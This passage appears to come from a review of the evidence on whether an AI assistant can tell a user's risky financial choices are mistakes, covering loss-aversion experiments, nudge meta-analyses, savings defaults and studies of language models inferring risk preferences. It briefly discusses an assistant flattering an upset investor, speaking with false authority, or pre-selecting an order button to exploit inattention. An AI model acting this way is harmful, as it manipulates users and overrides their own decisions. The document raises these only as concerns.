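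Even these figures may overstate support for the axioms. An abstract rule can seem attractive until someone points out what it forbids, such as avoiding a gamble because you would regret losing it. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants no arguments against the rules. In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom, and they rated the argument against it as more convincing. A user might likewise agree with an assistant that past losses should not matter, then reject that principle when thinking about their own shares.

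### The same patterns without any risk

If people make the same choices with and without risk, those choices cannot come from an attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested for this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten were empty. In the risky version, people would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average amount per box, a certain $22.50.

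Earlier experiments with gambles had found a fourfold pattern. People tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also tend to pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss but gamble to escape a likely one. In the main experiment, with 184 participants, the pattern was 97% as strong for the mirrors as for the gambles. People who showed it strongly in one kind of task also tended to show it strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62 for all the anomalies together).

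Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong without risk as with it. The mirror of a coin flip to win $14 or lose $10 pays $2 for certain. Yet on average people wanted a considerably larger prize before they would accept, so they turned down certain profits. Oprea concludes that people find it hard to combine several amounts into one value and use rough shortcuts instead, whether or not there is any risk. If so, much of what looks like a taste for or against risk in these experiments is error, and an assistant should not preserve it. Oprea claims only that choices like these are unlikely to reveal people's real attitudes to risk or loss reliably, not that people have no such attitudes.

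Critics replied that many participants were confused. In a reanalysis presented on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu found that three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles roughly as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

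Careless answers can also look like the fourfold pattern. If someone picks values at random between $0 and $25, their average answer will be $12.50. That is too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and too low for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50.

Oprea responded that even people who made no comprehension errors still showed the pattern in riskless tasks when one looked at means instead of medians. Both claims can be true, because more than half of a group may give the exact value while a sizeable minority make errors in the same direction. If so, the case for dismissing any particular user's attitude to risk would be weaker, since that user may belong to the majority who valued the mirrors correctly.

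### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments, with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions, that tested whether there is a reliable way to detect poor choices. It calls a choice improvable if someone with the chooser's own aims and information, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. A traveller who books the first acceptable flight instead of comparing forty may be sensibly saving effort, but an assistant that can compare all forty in a moment could still find them a better one.

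A person's choice could be improved if they misunderstand the options, fail to find the one that best serves their aims, or misjudge what their aims are. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could prove that someone has misjudged their aims. If a person knows all the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, citing those effects again doesn't prove that they are mistaken. The same applies to an investor who knows the odds and the sums at stake and still wants to double.

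Their participants chose between a certain sum and a chance of $30. When the chance was 80%, worth $24 on average, the certain sum was either $23 or $25. A risk-neutral person would take the certain sum half the time, but in the main experiment participants took it about three quarters of the time. They took more risks when the researchers multiplied both chances by 0.2, for instance by offering a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. This shift, which economists call the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory.

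Bernheim and colleagues then applied three tests to choices like these:

| Test | What marks a choice as improvable | What the results imply about caution over small sums |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person misstates the chances or prizes | It does not come from misunderstanding |
| Confidence | The person rates their confidence below 50 out of 100 | It is sound, and boldness is suspect |
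| Pattern matching | A similar pattern appears in riskless tasks | It is an error |

Participants who described the options correctly took the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who did not. When participants expressed low confidence, they chose the safer option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. But when the researchers replaced the chance of $30 with a formula for a certain payment, such as 0.8 × $30, participants still chose the option that required no calculation 64% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%.

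The understanding test is the most convincing of the three because it checks for a particular error. But in the riskless tasks, where there is a correct answer, it failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices. It would probably miss more in real gambles, which require people to do more than identify the larger of two sums.

The pattern-matching result depended largely on people who thought they were still gambling. When Bernheim and colleagues separated the two kinds of task and prominently reminded participants that one kind involved no risk, the 64% fell to 56%. In a version closer to Oprea's design, a reminder reduced the figure from 60% to 53%. In the real gambles, participants still chose the certain sum more than three quarters of the time. These results weaken the argument that caution over small sums is just a reaction to complexity. They are less decisive against Oprea's other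 findings, because the experiments did not involve losses and asked people to choose between two options rather than put a value on one.

### Why low confidence need not mean error

A user's doubt about an order doesn't necessarily mean the order is a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 participants to rate eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. For risky choices, the top-rated reason was that they could not know what their chosen option would pay in half of cases. In only 22% of cases, it suggested that they thought they could have chosen better, for instance by understanding the options more fully. Other people were nearly indifferent, or thought there was more than one right way to look at the choice. Someone can also be confident and wrong, so a high confidence rating doesn't show that a choice is sound.

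Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, dispute part of this interpretation. They suggest that people may be unsure which option is best for them because the outcome is uncertain. They repeated the exercise with 206 people and added a question to separate not knowing the payment from not knowing the best decision. In 74% of the answers that gave the unknown payment as the main reason, people said that it made them unsure of their best decision. Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 problems in which people had faced the same choice between a gamble and a certain sum five times in a row. The more variable the gamble's payments, the more people contradicted themselves (a correlation of 0.53).

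The reply is persuasive about what people mean by low confidence, but it does not make low confidence a test for error. Enke and Graeber say they never intended it as a general test. They think unusual risky choices may reflect imperfect information rather than a mistake or an unusual taste. If a user finds it hard to work out how much a gamble is worth to them, their order may be the best they can do with what they know about their own preferences, and the assistant may not know those preferences any better.

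### What an assistant could call a mistake

Some mistakes are easy to demonstrate. Rabin and Bazerman adapt a problem in which people make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people take the certain gain and then gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give them a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would give them the same chances of gaining $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better either way. In a later experiment that showed people the combined results for smaller sums, nobody picked the worse combination.

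An assistant with access to all of a user's accounts could find such cases. A user who is cautious with one account and gambles to recover a loss in another may be giving up money without reducing their overall risk. All four standards give the assistant a reason to point this out. The assistant cannot tell from the sums whether the user should become bolder in one account or more cautious in the other, but the user can decide once they see the alternatives.

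Rabin and Bazerman go further, arguing that people who refuse favourable bets are usually making a mistake by their own standards, unless a loss would change their lives. The gains forgone through small refusals add up, which is a good reason to tell a user what their caution is likely to cost. But this does not show that a particular refusal is a mistake, and Rabin and Bazerman acknowledge that people may want to make some allowance for their feelings about risk.

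If an assistant used a general test for mistakes, the choice of test could favour one kind of user. An assistant that questioned every low-confidence order would mostly challenge people who take risks, because they can't know what they will get. An assistant that used pattern matching would instead challenge people for being careful with small sums. Either way, the developer would have built in a preference for safety or for risk while claiming only to correct errors.

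Bernheim and colleagues therefore think it is worse to flag a sound choice than to miss a poor one, at least when the aim is to overrule people. Even when someone has clearly misunderstood the options, the opposite choice may not be better. In the riskless tasks, 65% of the choices that followed an incorrect description were still correct. If an investor has the odds wrong, the assistant should explain the correct odds and ask again, because the investor may have good reasons to place the same order.

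The upset investor might pass the understanding test by correctly stating that doubling is an even bet to gain or lose $1,000. The assistant could not then call the order a misunderstanding, but the order still might not reflect a lasting preference. The reconsideration experiments don't settle this, because they did not study people who had just lost their own money. The closest evidence is still the tight limits people set after losing a bet in the experiment by Heimer and colleagues, where each bet was only 50 cents.

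## Whether steering people's risky choices leaves them better off

An assistant can influence an order even when it cannot show that the order is a mistake. It could suggest that the upset investor wait an hour, put the option to sell at the top of the list, or show the possible loss in red. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for changes like these, which influence behaviour by changing how options are presented, without removing any or making them much more costly. They said they aimed to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

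That test is easy to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it. When the university starts enrolling everyone automatically, she is glad. Ted, a smoker who wants to quit but has been unable to, succeeds after the government puts graphic images of disease on cigarette packets, and he is glad too.

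The test is inconclusive when the nudge itself shapes what the person wants. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with a high deductible, the amount she must pay before the insurance does. She likes the plan and keeps it. If her default were instead an expensive plan with a low deductible, she would like and keep that one. She bears much more financial risk with the first plan, but she would judge herself well off with either. Sunstein accepts that whoever sets the default must then look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The test still rules out any default that Mary would dislike.

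Sugden replies that even someone's later approval of a choice can depend on how they are looking at it. Sunstein imagines Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden adds that Thomas might read a website about the risks shortly before surgery and wish he had refused. Likewise, an investor could approve of selling after the assistant mentions that they could lose another $1,000, then regret it after reading about shares that recovered. If a developer asks users whether they are happy with a nudge, their answers will partly reflect what they have just been thinking about.

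Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want this kind of help. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, asking whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered problems of any size in any part of life, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. Majorities in several countries support nudges towards healthier living, but some of those supporters may mainly want the nudges for other people.

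Sunstein calls a satellite navigation device mildly paternalistic, because its directions are presented as better than the driver's own sense of the route. Sugden answers that the word stops being useful if it covers all the expertise we voluntarily hire. An assistant that a user has asked for help with saving is more like the navigation device than like a government, although the user's goal is in doubt in a way that a driver's chosen destination is not.

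### How large the effects are

Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 estimates of the effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43, nearly medium on the scale used earlier. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* to allow for unpublished, unsuccessful studies, and the average fell to 0.04.

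| Type of nudge or subject | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure of the choice, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The estimate for nudges that change the structure of the choice is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43. The result for financial nudges is firmer, because the data were about 41 times as likely if their average effect was zero as if it was nonzero.

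Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Data Colada used the original 0.43 as an example of the problem with averaging very different studies, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the corrected figure for the same reason. Maier and colleagues' method assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and it implies a standard deviation of about 0.3. If so, about 55% of nudges push people the intended way and 45% push them the other way. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so there would have to be many unpublished nudges that backfired. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* points out that the data fit equally well if most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire.

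Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.60), using only the positive results and a method that does not assume a bell curve. It also predicts that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. This is a good reason to think that some nudges work, though a few of the largest effects are misleading. The largest, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everybody who finished the main course got the same score, which left little variation between people and inflated the effect. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It is also debatable whether a bigger portion counts as a nudge.

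The dispute is less reassuring for an assistant that handles money. Finance was the only subject in which Maier and colleagues found no evidence that effects varied between studies, so it is harder to argue there that a few nudges have much stronger effects than the average.

Government trials give a more practical idea of what to expect. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged. The increase was 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in journals, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the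 nudges. An increase of 1.4 points is worth having when a letter costs pennies and goes to a million people, but a nudge that small will probably not change what any one user does.

### What happens to savings defaults over time

Automatic enrolment in retirement savings, the standard example of a successful nudge, greatly increases the number of employees who contribute but has a smaller effect on how much they end up with. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

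Projecting from employees' first year, as early research did, would suggest that these policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues put the increase at 0.6% after accounting for what happened later. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Part of the difference arose because employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. Edna might have joined within a couple of years anyway. Many employees also left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Even among employees who stayed, fewer accepted each yearly increase. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance was around 60% in the plans run by Vanguard, a large investment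 company. But even when Choi and colleagues assumed the higher rate, the effects stayed well below the early projections.

Most of the employees opted out of an increase in saving, which is the closest we have to evidence of whether they approved. That evidence is ambiguous, because a person may turn down extra saving either because they need the money now or because next year always seems a better time to start. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which the same bias towards the present explains both why defaults raise saving at first and why people spend the savings when they change jobs.

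Choi and colleagues suggest automatically carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job. An assistant could do this for a user who wanted it, since the user can keep the same assistant after changing employers. It could also find out whether the user wanted it, whereas employers apply defaults without asking.

### When changing behaviour does not help

Even a lasting change in behaviour may not leave people better off. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested fuel-economy labels for cars and health labels for sugary drinks. People bought fewer fuel-inefficient cars and fewer sugary drinks, as intended, but the labels may have lowered welfare. The effect on welfare depends on who responds, as well as how much people respond on average.

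Suppose two investors see a warning about shares. By their own standards, Ana holds 10 percentage points too much in shares and Ben holds the right amount. The warning has no effect on Ana, but Ben sells 10 points' worth. Neither is better off, and Ben is now as far from his right amount as Ana is from hers. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the total harm has doubled. Yet the average error has fallen from 5 points too much to zero, so the warning would seem successful if judged only by averages.

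Nudges can also be unpleasant. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studies reports that compare a household's energy use with that of other homes. The reports increased welfare overall, but the usual methods overstated the gain because they left out the burden on recipients. Allcott and Kessler estimate that sending the reports only to suitable households would double the benefit. An assistant that knows its user is well placed to target its warnings in this way. It could warn Ana and leave Ben alone, if it could tell which of them a warning would help.

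### Showing investment results less often

Most of these studies concern saving, energy or food. The best-known attempt to change risk-taking itself is to show investors their returns less often. Investments that do well on average still lose money in many short periods, so someone who dislikes losses and checks often will see many losses and take less risk. Economists call this myopic loss aversion.

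In 1997, the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea with a bet that had a one-in-three chance of a 250% gain and a two-in-three chance of losing the whole stake. Consider somebody who puts 100 into each of three rounds and counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains. A single round is worth

(1/3) × 250 − 1.5 × (2/3) × 100 = −16.7

so they would refuse it. Over three rounds, they lose 300 with a chance of 8/27, and otherwise finish ahead by 50, 400 or 750. The three rounds together are worth

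(12/27) × 50 + (6/27) × 400 + (1/27) × 750 − 1.5 × (8/27) × 300 = 5.6

so they would accept. The chance of seeing a loss has dropped from 67% to 30%, although the bets and the person's dislike of losses are the same.

Gneezy and Potters let some people decide and see results every round, and others only every three rounds. The second group was expected to invest more. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, repeated the experiment with 2,245 students in six versions, some with more realistic returns. The second group invested more in all six, with effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.45. In the most realistic version, each round brought either a 25% gain or a 10% loss, and the money carried over through 30 rounds. Students who decided every three rounds kept 12 percentage points more of their balance in the risky investment.

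The investment gained 1.67% a round on average, so those 12 points added about 0.2% of the balance each round, or $18 for someone with $9,000. That is a benefit if the students wanted more money. Schwaiger and colleagues did not ask them whether they were glad to have taken the extra risk.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. The median student finished in ten minutes and earned €2.49. Laibson and Madrian (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, found no effect on investment in shares when the returns were realistic or when several days passed between the choice and the result. Schwaiger and colleagues reply that most earlier studies, including those that found no effect, had too few participants to detect effects of this size reliably. Small samples may explain the conflicting results on realistic returns, but a ten-minute experiment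 provides little evidence about delays of several days. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a field experiment by Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in which professional traders who saw prices less often put about a third more into risky assets. Schwaiger and colleagues note that this field experiment differed from the original experiment in several other ways.

To use these findings, an assistant would need to know which part of the treatment works. Students in the slower group saw their results less often, but they also had fewer chances to change their investments. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) varied the two separately in two large studies and found that the effect came from the number of chances to revise an investment, not the number of reports. This is hard to reconcile with the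 result for professional traders. It also means that the gentler version of the policy, such as hiding the daily share price from a nervous user, might achieve nothing. Stopping the user from trading for a month might work, but that is closer to a restriction than a nudge.

The treatment would suit the second user, who panicked in the first bad week, but it would not obviously help the investor who wants to double. In these experiments, making fewer decisions led people to take more risk on a favourable investment, whereas this investor's share is an even bet.

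### Locks, waiting periods and warnings

Gamblers often need help taking less risk. Betting sites can offer deposit limits, which cap how much a customer pays in, and self-exclusion, which shuts the customer out for a time. These tools work openly, unlike a cafeteria layout that steers what people eat, and people who use them are in effect saying that they do not trust their later choices. Sugden therefore thinks that the popularity of these tools is a better measure of self-control problems than a survey.

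Sugden's example is a "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. He cites a 2016 news report that customers of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. If nobody pressed the button twice, that would be 156,000 people over a year, or nearly 6% of users. The true share is probably lower, since some people must have used it repeatedly.

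These figures support Sugden's view that most people do not ask for restraint, at least on a site they have chosen to gamble on, though thousands do. Low use does not prove that few people would benefit, because some gamblers who need a lock will never request one. The figures also do not measure whether people who locked their accounts gambled less over the following months, moved to another site, or were glad of the lock when it ended.

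An assistant that controls a user's payments could close one of these gaps by refusing transfers to all betting sites, whereas a lock on a single account leaves the other sites open. The user would have to set this up in advance, as with a Ulysses contract. If the user can lift the block at once, it will probably do little, like the limits that most people overrode in the experiment by Heimer and colleagues.

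A waiting period is a weaker restraint, because users still get what they ordered if they still want it afterward. For example, a trading app might wait an hour before placing any order that adds to a losing position. The cost would usually be small. A share that typically moves by 5.6% in a month moves by about 0.5% in an hour of trading, or about $43 on a $9,000 order, and the move is as likely to help the investor as to hurt them. If the app waited until the same time the next day, the typical move would be about $110. The benefit depends on whether the wish to win back the loss fades during the wait, which the reconsideration experiments did not test.

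Warnings restrict people even less, but the evidence for them is also weaker. After correction for publication bias, nudges that only provide information had an average effect of zero, and a reminder did not help investors who had set their own selling limits. Some information does work. A picture persuaded more students to accept a favourable series of gambles, but it corrected a very large error about the odds. A banner telling the investor that shares can fall would not correct any error, because the investor has just watched a share fall.

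### The motives of the people who steer

Whoever designs a nudge has to decide which choice it should encourage. To study how people make such decisions, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked participants to choose which options other people would have, where some options paid sooner and others paid more later. Many participants removed the options that paid sooner, believing this would help. They acted more as if they wanted others to live up to the participants' own aspirations than as if they were protecting others from temptations they themselves struggled to resist.

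The experiment was about patience, but the same could easily happen with risk. A developer who admires steady saving may assume that all users would be cautious on reflection, while one who made a fortune from a start-up may assume they would favor risk. Both would believe they were helping users by the users' own standards. Sunstein's test should prevent this, but as Mary's case shows, users may approve of whichever default they get. A developer who checks only for approval could impose a personal ideal without realizing it.

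AI systems can improve or worsen the effects of steering people's risky choices. Someone who sets one default for a million people must guess what most of them want, whereas an assistant can ask each user. Nagaraj favours such personal support over giving everyone the same nudge, though his simulation of it tested AI agents rather than human investors.

Nagaraj also warns that an AI system may flatter users by amplifying what they say they want, or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking for themselves. An assistant might flatter the upset investor by agreeing that the share is sure to bounce back, or might declare with authority that doubling is irrational. Both claims would be wrong, because the share is an even bet and reasonable people disagree about whether to take even bets.

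People also tend to value an outcome more, and regret it less, when they feel the decision was theirs. Suppose an assistant steers the investor into selling and the price then falls another 5.6%. The investor has avoided losing about $500 more on the original shares, but may feel little satisfaction because the choice was not really their own. If the price rises instead, they will blame the assistant. Nagaraj concludes that systems should support people's thinking but leave the final decision to them.

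### Prompting thought and relying on inattention

Some nudges work by getting people to think, while others rely on inattention. Suppose the assistant asks the investor, "You planned to sell at this price. Do you still want to buy?" The question works only if the investor considers it. The assistant could instead open an order form with "sell" already selected, expecting an upset investor to press the button without reading, but this would fail if the investor noticed. One way to tell the two kinds of nudge apart is to ask whether the nudge would still work if the assistant explained it. The question would still work, but the pre-selected button mostly would not.

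Supporters of all four standards could accept the question. Those who would follow the present choice can use it to check that the order is what the user wants, so long as the assistant accepts the answer and does not keep asking until the user gives in. For those who would follow the reflective preference, asking is an easy way to get closer to that preference. Defenders of the prior plan might worry that asking invites the user to abandon the plan, but would prefer it to the assistant obeying without asking. Somebody who favours an outside standard could see the question as what any decent adviser would ask.

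Defenders of the three views would disagree about the pre-selected button. It defeats the purpose of following the present choice, because the investor ordered a purchase and the form turns their carelessness into a sale. Defenders of the reflective preference could accept it only with good evidence that the investor would want to sell when calm, and the investor's approval afterwards would not be enough. Defenders of the prior plan object less to inattention itself. A stop order also takes effect while the user is doing something else, but the user set it up for that purpose, so an assistant that carries it out is not tricking anybody. A button that the developer pre-selected without the user's knowledge was not part of any plan the user made.

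A pre-selected button is easiest to justify when someone other than the user sets the standard for what leaves them better off, because the user doesn't have to agree with the result. A developer who thought nobody should add to a losing investment could pre-select "sell" for every customer. A broker that earned a fee on each trade could use the same form to pre-select "buy".

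## Whether an assistant can learn either preference

A developer who does not want to pre-select "buy" or "sell" for everybody has to let the assistant find out what each user wants. No assistant can observe a preference directly. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that it has only proxies, such as the user's prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details. These proxies reveal different things:

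| What the assistant sees | What it mainly reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An order for now | The momentary preference | Whether the preference will outlast the mood |
| A standing instruction | The prior plan | Whether the user made the plan carefully |
| Past choices | Many momentary preferences together | Whether they show a taste or a habit the user regrets |
| Answers to questions | Whatever the user thinks when the assistant asks | Whether the user was calm and would act on the answer |
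| Signs of mood | The user's state | What the user would choose in another state |

An assistant can probably get closest to the user's reflective preference by asking when the user is calm and can see the odds, then checking that the user gives the same answer on another day.

Signs of a user's mood, such as swearing or sending an order at three in the morning, might help an assistant predict that the user will later disown the order. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also infer caution from frequent questions about worst cases, but in 2024 they knew of no research on how people express risk attitudes in ordinary language. A user who usually takes risks might ask the same questions during an anxious week.

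Even a good mood detector would raise many false alarms if users would stand by most of their orders. Suppose users would disown 50 of every 1,000 orders once calm, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 40 orders that users would disown and 95 that they would stand by, so about 70% of its warnings are wrong. The detector also can't identify what the user would prefer instead.

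### Instructions compared with past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more about a person's risk attitude from their words or from their choices. The 267 participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look at their earlier choices while writing. Ellis and Huang gave each participant's 13 choices to one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each participant then made 13 new choices, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use them to score the agents. Participants had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly because a cash bonus could depend on their own choices or on either agent's.

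| What the agent received | Share of later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from harder problems or from problems like Allais's puzzle. In the easy problems, one lottery was clearly better, so most people chose alike and their choices did little to distinguish one person from another.

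The gap between 74% and 71% was statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice over 13 problems. Even with the full record of past choices, the agent predicted only about 1.2 more choices than it could with no information. A standard expected-utility model that Ellis and Huang fitted to the same choices did no better, at 75%. Some of the remaining error probably comes from people choosing inconsistently, since the students in the retirement experiment often answered the same question differently a few weeks later.

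People seem to have had trouble putting their attitudes into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for those Claude wrote. The instructions also worked worst for people whose choices often violated expected utility theory in the way Allais described. Among people who never made such choices, the two agents performed about equally well. Among those who made them at every opportunity, the advantage of past choices was about six percentage points larger. Whether this favours past choices depends on whether the violations are preferences or mistakes.

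Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When one agent did better, only 56% of participants had picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Developers may therefore not be able to rely on users to decide which kind of evidence their assistant should use.

The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the two models behaved differently when the instructions pointed to one lottery and the past choices to the other. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference. If so, a user's choice of product can determine whether the assistant gives more weight to their instructions or their past choices, probably without the user knowing.

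The experiment cannot show which agent served people's reflective preferences, because the score measures agreement with what they chose a few minutes later. Suppose a user tells the agent always to take the higher average return, and would stand by that after careful thought, but misreads two of the 13 new problems. An agent that follows the instruction perfectly scores 11 out of 13, or 85%, while one that repeats both mistakes scores 100% despite serving the user worse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's words and choices diverge, their true preferences may be unclear. No participant suffered a loss between the two sets of choices, so the results also do not show whether either agent would have recognised the upset investor's order as unusual.

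### Which questions to ask

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting an assistant to a user's choices between hypothetical lotteries. This advice is compatible with Ellis and Huang's results, because Ellis and Huang used real money and predicted only more lottery choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues want to predict decisions about flights, savings and other ordinary matters, which lottery choices have predicted poorly. Which of two people appears more cautious can even depend on the method used to measure their risk preferences. People also appear much more risk-averse when they sell a lottery than when they buy one, and they respond differently when they choose between two lotteries than when they put a price on each. Hypothetical stakes add the bias that Holt and Laury found with their price list.

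Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness from 0 to 10. The ratings were a fairly reliable measure of people's general attitude to risk and helped predict what they did in experiments with real payoffs. Reports of traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation were also informative.

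Clatterbuck and colleagues also favour track records, since an assistant with access to a trading app can see what the user did when real money was at stake. But the record may not show which alternatives the user considered, so the assistant might infer a preference about an option the user never noticed. If the assistant instead asks users to describe their past behaviour, they may forget ordinary days and recall only unusual events, such as a missed flight.

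They propose starting with the 0-to-10 question and sorting users into five broad classes. For an international flight, the assistant would plan for someone who answers 0 or 1 to reach the airport six hours early, someone in the middle three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. It would then adjust to the user's behaviour and feedback, but only within one area of life. In Dohmen's data, people's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at about 0.5, so someone who likes to reach the gate as it closes may still want their pension invested cautiously.

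This approach could help an assistant notice when an order is out of character, such as an order to double a losing stake from an investor who rated themselves 3 out of 10 for financial risk in an ordinary week. But the rating doesn't show that the investor would reject the order on reflection. And if they keep doubling losing stakes, the assistant might move them to a bolder class, so it also has to ask whether they regret those trades.

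### Fitting a language model to a risk profile

An assistant must be able to act on a user's risk attitude as well as learn it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested this with small open models. Telling a model to be bold or cautious moved it in the right direction. On a standard questionnaire about financial risk, one model scored 23 by default, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. But these prompts gave only rough control, and adding up to 40 example choices did not help the models match a precise target. Retraining did help, and with the more successful of two methods, the models made the target choice in 85% to 98% of new problems.

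The targets were mathematical utility functions, which are more orderly than people. The finding that examples in the prompt fail may also be out of date, since Claude Opus 4.5 learned about as much from 13 choices as a standard economic model did. If such examples now work, personal assistants could avoid retraining a whole model for each user, which Reusens and colleagues note is expensive and hard to scale.

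An assistant might instead guess the user's attitude from who they are. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people that included details such as age, job and hobbies. One model classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving, and the other classified 66% and 4.5%. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with research that finds women more cautious on average. But a difference in averages does not justify treating nearly every woman as cautious, and the labels can't be checked against real choices because the people are invented.

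The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Liu and colleagues had them value gambles on behalf of the same 400 people, the differences between men and women, and between young and old, disappeared. The researchers then trained the models to match each person's risk label, and report better results on complex tasks. But the labels came from the same kind of simple classification, so this training could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate about anyone.

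### When the answers change

People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw six of the cases twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so least often when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient. If a user departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, an assistant that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

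These were moral judgements about other people rather than choices about one's own risks, but they raise the same problem of interpretation. Keswani and colleagues trained AI models to predict each person's answers. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable people also rose as they answered more questions after training. Purely random slips would have produced a steady error rate, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

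Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an assistant should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot separate these explanations, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

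Asking users again later might help. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks that asked them to rate an AI system's responses straight after a conversation, and again when an email on a related subject arrived. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Their trust in the response fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. Of the five scales tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five tests would produce at least one such result by chance roughly a fifth of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that the method is feasible than that people's views shift in a particular direction.

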